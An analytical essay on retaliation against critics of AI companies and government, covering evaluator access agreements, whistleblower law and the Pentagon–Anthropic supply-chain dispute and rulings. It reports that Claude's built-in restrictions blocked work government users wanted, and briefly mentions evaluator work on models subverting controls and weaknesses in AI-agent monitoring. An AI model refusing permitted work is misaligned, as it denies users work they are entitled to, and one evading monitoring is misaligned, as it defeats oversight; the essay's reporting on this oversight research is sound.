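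Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies fits the provision on security almost exactly. The bill would protect a report to someone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct, which could plausibly include a board member. It would not protect sending a document to three outside researchers for comments, so he and OpenAI would still have to argue about whether OpenAI fired him for the memo or for sharing the document.

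New York City is considering a different incentive in Menin's Introduction 2605, which would give whistleblowers a share of any fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law, BKReader reports. That might encourage someone who has already left a company or expects to. It would do less for an employee like Kim, who wanted xAI to change its tests while he was still there, and nothing for someone who warned about a danger that broke no law.

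The federal bill would also stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep these claims out of court. SpaceX has already fought over arbitration with eight former employees, who say it fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts. The Ninth Circuit has let them sue in court, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*, but they relied on an exception for sexual harassment disputes, and Kim's claims are about AI safety. If he signed an arbitration agreement, xAI could try to move his case to arbitration, and the public might never see Ba's messages from September 2025.

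## Contracts and access of outside evaluators and funded researchers

AI companies also depend on people they do not employ, including outside evaluators who test their models and researchers they fund at universities and think tanks. A company that tires of a critic in either group can let the contract expire without offering another, and doesn't have to dismiss, sue or suspend anyone.

Non-renewal is the hardest act to identify as retaliation. The company need not give a reason, and most of the likely reasons are ordinary, such as a smaller budget, a new model that needs a different kind of test, or a lawyer's concern about secrets. An expired contract also leaves no public statements to examine, whereas officials made such statements during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

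Contracts often end for ordinary reasons, so the end of a critic's contract is weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a company would drop a tester over a critical report, and that 40 per cent of contracts lapse each year for other reasons. Out of 100 critical testers, 46 would then lose their contracts (10 + 0.4 × 90). Criticism would play a part in ten of those 46 cases, or about 22 per cent. Four of the ten contracts would have lapsed anyway, so only six of the 46 testers, or 13 per cent, would have kept their contracts if they had not been critical. An account closure is stronger evidence if accounts rarely close for other reasons. If the company closes 1 per cent of accounts a year for other reasons, and has the same one in ten chance of closing a critic's account as punishment, criticism would contribute to about 92 per cent of the closures that critics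 suffer.

### Google's money and the Open Markets team

Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a team that studied monopolies at New America, a Washington think tank. On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a short statement on New America's website praising the fine and urging American regulators to act too. In August the New York Times reported that New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation. Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company and had chaired New America until 2016.

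Lynn said that Schmidt complained about the statement to Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president. The statement disappeared from the website and came back a few hours later. Slaughter then told Lynn by email that "the time has come for Open Markets and New America to part ways". She wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work", but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole". The Times also quoted an email she had sent him in 2016, before a conference on monopoly that Open Markets was organising. She wrote that New America was "trying to expand our relationship with Google" and told Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others".

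Slaughter denied that Google had lobbied her to expel the team. She blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to meet New America's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". Google also denied any part in the decision and said it respected the independence of the groups it funded, even when it disagreed with them.

Lynn had criticised Google, but New America ended the arrangement. If Google asked for that, or hinted that it might cut its funding, it retaliated through New America. If Slaughter acted alone because she feared for the funding, Google did not retaliate, though Lynn's team still lost its place at New America over the same statement. When a donor is large enough, the fear of losing its funding may produce this result without any threat.

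The 2016 email is the best evidence about Slaughter's thinking, because in it she linked Lynn's work to Google's money a year before the split. It doesn't show that Google asked for anything. Her remark about imperilling the institution is ambiguous, since a manager who keeps surprising his colleagues in public can also put an institution at risk. An investigator could test the collegiality explanation by checking whether other programme heads who had surprised Slaughter without offending a large donor kept their jobs. On the emails alone, Lynn's criticism of Google probably contributed to New America's decision, but the evidence that Google was involved in that decision is much weaker.

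### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator of the most capable AI models depends on companies more for access than for money. A think tank can look for another donor, but an evaluator can get access to Anthropic's unreleased models only from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of frontier models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged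 material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, units of model use that Anthropic normally sells. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consultancy it has also engaged as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded in the Accenture announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

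OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

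Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December for its pilot assessment of OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, that OpenAI pays for computing, and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

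METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement looks like contract work. He says the four agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to that of employees.

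Transluce's list of terms covers disputes about access and redaction, but not who may end the pilot early or on what grounds. A month before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't remove a government examiner whose report it dislikes.

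### METR's criticism as a test

METR criticised Anthropic several times before and after gaining employee-like access, so Anthropic's treatment of METR gives some idea of how the company responds to a critical evaluator.

| Date | What METR published about Anthropic | Access behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review of a report on the risk of sabotage by models | Unredacted internal review and test data |
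| March 2026 | Several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents | Three weeks of attacks on the systems by one METR employee |
| May 2026 | Finding that a risk report did not adequately support its conclusion | The report and extra non-public material |
| 20 October 2026 | Critical review of a later risk report | The internal version of the report only |
| 5 November 2026 | Two assessments of AI's part in Anthropic's research | About eleven weeks on site |

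In its May review, METR (2026) found "significant issues" with the rigour of Anthropic's argument and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report.

The October review reached a similar verdict on a different question, the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They wrote the review under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic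 did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

Other METR staff were already inside Anthropic by then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates their on-site work from 12 August to 29 October. So METR's access did not result from the October review or end with its publication, since the team stayed for another nine days. Anthropic had also seen the criticism before publication, when it reviewed the draft.

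The on-site work produced more unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that assessment, not just the categories in its October announcement.

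A redaction can hide an embarrassing finding as well as a secret, but this one doesn't look like a response to criticism. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions and say that the evidence was missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this made the work hard to verify, and said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

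OpenAI has also kept working with METR after criticism. In 2025 METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. In late September 2026 METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Three weeks later METR publicly reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and in November OpenAI named it as one of the four assessors.

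This record is evidence against the idea that either company drops an evaluator for any criticism, but much weaker evidence on whether they would ever do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named METR in a public essay in September as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every frontier company, and ejecting it a few weeks later would have made news. If a company willing to punish critics would still keep such a prominent evaluator 80 per cent of the time, and an unwilling company would keep it 98 per cent of the time, then someone who started with a 50 per cent estimate that Anthropic was willing should lower it only to 45 per cent.

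METR's criticism was also fairly mild on the most important question, the level of risk. In May and in both autumn reviews of the risk reports, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who worked in its offices for eleven weeks and then wrote that it should stop training its next model.

Evaluators may also hold back criticism to protect their relationships with companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice. But when an evaluator softens its criticism to keep its access,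 outsiders can't tell whether it kept that access because the company tolerates criticism or because the evaluator was cautious.

SE Gyges makes a stronger charge, that METR isn't independent at all. Gyges's evidence includes the free tokens and METR's own statement that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. The tokens seem the weaker point because METR could presumably survive without them. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The social ties are harder to dismiss, but they affect the test differently. If Anthropic's managers like and trust the people at METR, they may forgive criticism that they would not forgive from a stranger.

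A small laboratory with no friends at the company and no mention in the chief executive's essays would be a better test, because hardly anyone would notice if its contract lapsed after a harsh report.

### The lack of complaints

As of early December 2026, no evaluator, red-teamer or grantee of an AI company seems to have said publicly that a contract lapsed because of criticism. METR complained about the time it had to test o3 but did not suggest that OpenAI was punishing it.

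The nearest claim concerns Harvard. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation there, said in 2023 that the university had wound down her project to protect its relationship with Meta. The philanthropic organisation that Mark Zuckerberg runs with his wife had pledged Harvard $500 million. Harvard denied any donor influence and said its rules required a faculty member to lead such a project. Donovan was not a faculty member. Like Lynn, she accused an institution of protecting a donor, not a company of ending a contract.

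We would expect no public complaints if no tester had lost a contract in retaliation, but their absence would also be unsurprising if a few had. Testers may have signed a confidentiality agreement, fear that accusing one company will frighten off the next, or not know why their contract ended. If each affected tester had a one in ten chance of speaking out, five real cases would produce no public complaint 59 per cent of the time.

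Some arrangements are designed so that the public cannot tell when they end. METR let the four companies in its spring study leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. All four stayed, but if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn over a draft it disliked, readers would not have known that it had taken part.

### Terms that would expose a motive

Contracts could make such endings easier to interpret. The simplest change is a fixed term with limited grounds for ending it early, such as a security breach or failure to do the work. Companies rarely need to break a six-month contract in its third month, so an early ending would be more informative than an expiry.

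A fixed term also gives the company a convenient time to drop a critic. It would help if the company decided on renewal before it saw the results. OpenAI has partly done this with Transluce. Before the first pilot began, the two agreed that they intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so OpenAI could still decline, but people would ask why if it did so after a harsh first report.

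Companies could also promise to give written reasons for ending a contract. Suppose a company tells Ines, whose laboratory tests its models for biological risks, in writing that it is ending her contract because it has no money for such tests. Two months later, it hires another laboratory to do the same tests. The written reason is now evidence of pretext. If the company had given no reason, it could say that it had simply wanted a change. A vague reason such as "changing priorities" would defeat the purpose, so the contract should require the company to say what changed and when it decided to end the contract.

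A notice period of perhaps 60 days would matter most when an evaluator is about to publish. A company that can end access overnight can stop an unfinished report as well as punish the evaluator for a finished one. With notice, the evaluator could complete her tests, so the company would gain less by ending the contract.

Finally, someone outside the company's management should be able to read its messages about the decision. The safe-harbour proposal for suspended testers included an independent appeal of this sort. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already lets Transluce take disputes about access and redaction to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation, so it is less independent than an outside arbitrator, but it could see documents that journalists will not. Extending its remit to contracts that are ended early or not renewed would be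 a small change.

Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion over ending evaluators' contracts and access. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models and plans worth billions to a rival, so a company that suspects a leak must be able to remove her at once. Some evaluators also do poor work, and a company that had to justify every termination might keep a mediocre one to avoid a dispute. Written reasons can also become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers will make them bland.

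Most of these objections concern speed or secrecy, and the contract terms can allow for both. A company could cut off a suspected leaker immediately, explain why to a reviewer within a week, and keep the explanation confidential. The public would only need to know that the contract ended early and whether the reviewer accepted the reason.

The objection that evaluation is voluntary is harder to answer. A company that finds the terms too burdensome can refuse to admit anyone, and the public would learn less than it does now. METR offered its silent exit partly because it needed companies to take part. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, would stop a company from punishing an evaluator through its budget, but the company would still control the laptops and access. Only a law requiring outside evaluation would remove that control, and even then a company that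 could choose its own evaluator might choose a friendlier one the next time.

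## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company was the government's critic, and the government cut it off. The case is useful because judges had an internal record of the decision, which outsiders rarely get when a private company cuts someone off. Two courts ruled on the government's motive and reached different conclusions.

### From contract talks to exclusion

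American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei made similar arguments publicly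 in an essay in January 2026 and a New York Times interview in February. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, also argued the Pentagon's case publicly.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

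President Trump responded the next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with it.

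On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated the day before, that formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Five days later it challenged one designation, along with the orders of 27 February, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### Lin's two rulings

Lin temporarily blocked the measures she was reviewing on 26 March. She wrote that nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier willing to accept its terms, so the question was why the government had gone further (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the evidence supported an inference that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, and called this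 "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

By August the government had filed its full record. Lin then ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, without a trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She applied a two-step test much like the one in *Mt. Healthy*, including the same-decision defence.

The most direct evidence was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, containing the government's whole rationale. He gave four reasons why Anthropic had become a greater risk: it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, it had asked for an approval role in military operations, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation, and it had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the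 department.

The government answered that it had treated Anthropic's public conduct as a sign that the company could not be trusted. That distinction is fair in principle, because a buyer can learn about a supplier from how it behaves in a dispute. But the Pentagon inferred from open complaints that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models. A company that publishes its objections seems, if anything, less likely to act on them in secret. Lin found that the government had not explained how it drew that inference.

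### Conduct that did not fit the stated fear

Lin also compared the fear of sabotage with what officials did before and after the designation. Before it, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to keep supplying its models, which would have been reckless if he believed that Anthropic might poison them.

Michael's behaviour was also odd if he suspected Anthropic of sabotage. On 2 March he called Anthropic hostile and an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

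In April Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, in talks that Anthropic called productive, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. This evidence is somewhat weaker than Michael's email, because other officials were involved and circumstances had changed. An agency might also trust a company to help find security holes without wanting its model in a weapons system. But the government did not give Lin that explanation or any other.

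The breadth of the penalties was even harder to reconcile with a military risk. Lin pointed out in March that Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's order, a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not be a defence contractor. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order and stopped defending it, but had not withdrawn it.

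The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A week later Michael discussed only the risk of a future update containing something harmful, and the government eventually told Lin that live access was not its "true concern". Michael may have honestly misunderstood the technology and changed his account when corrected, but even then the mistake suggests that nobody had checked the central claim before the designation.

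The procedure supports the same conclusion. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had.

One piece of the government's evidence came too late to have influenced the decision. The government cited an internal message in which Amodei told staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". Amodei wrote the message on 27 February, but the government's own index dated the article that revealed it to 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation.

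### Would a silent refusal have led to the same result?

The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused the term privately. Lin rejected this because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years while officials praised Claude and granted the company clearances, and because nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. This is good evidence, but the Pentagon had only recently begun to insist on unrestricted use, so its tolerance of the old terms is weaker evidence of how it would have reacted to a private refusal in 2026.

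Lin's other reason is weaker. The government had said in a filing that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever contract it signed, and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided exclusion by accepting the term. But Hegseth had offered it that option on 24 February. A risk that the government's lawyers raised months later is poor evidence of what he would have done if Amodei had said yes.

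Lin did not hold that hostile remarks always prove retaliation. She distinguished a 2026 case, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, in which the Ninth Circuit had upheld an executive order despite hostile talking points that accompanied it. That order, she wrote, contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the orders themselves and in the memo that justified the designation.

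### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit saw the dispute differently from the start, and in April three of its judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered it. In their order, they wrote that Anthropic's refusal prompted Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

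The same D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority first cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks, which had more than once blocked work that government users wanted done. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way overseas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas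 on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

This is a different danger from the one Lin found implausible. A saboteur needs a way into the system, which Anthropic did not have, but a model trained to refuse certain requests could fail in the middle of an operation even if nobody at Anthropic touched it or wanted it to fail. So evidence that Anthropic could not reach an installed model does little to answer Katsas's concern. At the argument in May, Katsas said that the model might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

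Lin's findings weaken the factual basis for that concern. She described one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one made for national security work, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. She also found that an Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude in a conversation with a supplier, but that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object. If these are the incidents the majority had in mind, they are fairly weak support for calling Claude dangerous. The Pentagon also tested each model before installing it, and could have tested it on the tasks it cared about.

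On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Above all, it deferred to the executive, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

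Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, had made a similar argument against Lin's August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders. The objection is reasonable and would justify replacing Claude, but it is much less clear that it would justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work.

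### Henderson's dissent and the next appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May argument, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on that point. On her reading, a supplier that openly limits how customers may use its product is not the kind of threat Congress had in mind, and the exclusion is unlawful whatever Hegseth's motive was.

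Others have criticised the majority on similar grounds. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress had indicated which threats it meant. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

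On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal against her August ruling too.

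### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts reviewed partly different acts under different laws, so they could disagree about the outcome without contradicting each other on every point.

| | Lin, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
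| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt and fair |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

Lin had to decide whether an American company that insisted on its contract terms could be an adversary likely to commit sabotage, and she thought the idea absurd. The 2018 law's definition covers a wider range of people, so the majority could uphold a designation under it without calling Anthropic an enemy.

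The majority also did not have to defend the most extreme measures, Trump's ban on Claude at civilian agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, and its ruling does not revive them. Anthropic could therefore win in San Francisco and lose in Washington, and the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its own systems.

The rulings are hard to reconcile on motive, however. Hegseth's two letters have the same date, and he is unlikely to have been punishing Anthropic in one and managing a risk in the other. The D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin had probably read the same memo.

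The majority and Lin may disagree partly because they compared the refusal with different kinds of speech. According to Stanciuc, the majority contrasted it with Anthropic's general support for AI regulation. Those views are an unlikely motive for the exclusion, because Anthropic had held them for years while the Pentagon kept buying Claude. Lin was concerned with Anthropic's more recent public attack on the Pentagon's position in the talks. Even if Hegseth didn't mind Amodei's opinions on regulation, he may have minded being criticised in the newspapers during a negotiation.

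### Separating the refusal from the criticism

A supplier can refuse a contract term without criticising it in public, or accept the term and criticise it later. Anthropic refused and criticised in the same statement on 26 February. The order followed the next day, so its timing cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked it.

Other evidence does help, once the Pentagon's security explanation is split into a fear of sabotage and a wish to use Claude without restrictions.

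| Evidence | If the Pentagon feared sabotage | If it wanted the restrictions gone | If it was punishing criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Hard to explain | Expected, as this would have removed them | Little bearing |
| Ultimatum tied to accepting the term | Hard to explain, as a saboteur could also sign | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
| "Very close" email after the designation | Hard to explain | Expected, if the new draft solved the problem | Possible, if the talks and the punishment ran separately |
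| Memo's complaints about the press | Weak support | Surprising | Expected |
| Ban reaching civilian agencies and unrelated business | Hard to explain | Understandable as pressure | Expected |

Lin's evidence strongly undercuts the claim that officials feared sabotage. It is much less effective against the simpler explanation that the Pentagon wanted a model without Anthropic's restrictions and was angry that it could not have one. That explanation fits both Hegseth's threat and Michael's email.

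The breadth of the penalties is also more ambiguous than it looks. On 24 February, before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies if it refused the term. The severity of the penalties therefore shows that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, but they may have wanted to punish its refusal and deter other suppliers from refusing too. Lin replied that Hegseth made the threat only after the quarrel had reached the press, which is true, but the negotiations had also reached a deadlock by then.

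The public statements suggest both motives. Lin read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure. But in the same sentence of his post, Trump also accused Anthropic of forcing the department to obey its terms of service, which sounds like a complaint about the contract. Hegseth's attack on "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" fits Lin's reading better.

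Michael's memo makes the case for retaliation strong because he named the press campaign in it as one of his reasons. Criticism very probably contributed to the decision, but it is less certain that the criticism was a but-for cause, since Hegseth had threatened the same designation over the refusal alone. The majority could therefore be right that the refusal drove the decision, even if Lin is also right that the criticism made it worse.

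### What applies to private companies

Much of the law in these rulings has no equivalent for an AI company that drops a critic. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no. A private company's lawyer could answer that the First Amendment does not apply.

A company also has no general duty to give notice, consider gentler measures or act reasonably towards a supplier unless a contract or statute requires it.

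The D.C. Circuit majority deferred to the officials whom the law had put in charge of weighing military risks. That decision was about who should judge the risk, so it adds no evidence that the officials were sincere. Nor does anyone owe an AI company the same deference when it calls a critic a security threat, although the company may well know things about its own systems that outsiders don't.

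The problem of separating a business disagreement from speech about it also arises between AI companies and their critics. Suppose Lena's laboratory tests an AI company's models, and the company asks for a new clause that would let it delay her reports indefinitely. She refuses and publishes an article calling the clause a gag. The company then ends her contract. Her refusal is enough to explain that decision, since the company wanted the clause.

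The best comparison would be a laboratory that refused the same clause privately. If the company let that laboratory continue on the old terms, Lena probably lost the contract because of her article. A laboratory that signed the clause and then criticized it in print would also help, because it would show how the company treats criticism when there is no refusal. Neither comparison was available for Anthropic. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and no other company seems to have refused the term privately.

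Without such comparisons, an investigator can look at whether the company did more than the disagreement required. Lena's refusal explains why her testing contract ended, but not why the company would also close her staff's ordinary customer accounts or urge other firms not to hire her. The investigator would then need to know when the company first threatened those steps. If it had warned her before the article that it would take them if she refused the clause, it was probably using the accounts to force her to sign. If it threatened them only after the article appeared, the article is the more likely reason.

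## How often critics lose access, and which cases become known

Emil Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons in an internal memo, which became public through a lawsuit. No frontier AI company seems to have admitted anything similar about a customer or an outside researcher. A single web search in December 2026 found no company that had openly revoked someone's access because of criticism. This is weak evidence, because a search can't find private emails or confidential settlements and may miss a company that gave the reason in different words. The closest statement from an AI company was to an employee, when Google told Timnit Gebru that her departure would be immediate because of her message to colleagues.

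### Nvidia's email to Hardware Unboxed

The chip company Nvidia did put such a reason in writing in December 2020, when it told Hardware Unboxed, a YouTube channel that reviews graphics cards, that it would stop sending free copies of its own-brand Founders Edition cards. The channel concentrated on how fast cards ran with rasterisation, the standard way of drawing a game's graphics. Nvidia wanted more attention for ray tracing, a newer method that simulates how light travels. According to Hardware Unboxed, the company offered to revisit the decision "should your editorial direction change".

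*The ugly side of Nvidia*, by Lal and Franco, quotes more of the email, in which Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo complained that the reviews had "largely discounted" the company's other technologies. Lal and Franco were hardly neutral, since they write for TechSpot, which publishes the channel's reviews in written form, but Nvidia didn't dispute the email. Well-known reviewers protested, and less than 48 hours later Nvidia apologised and withdrew the email.

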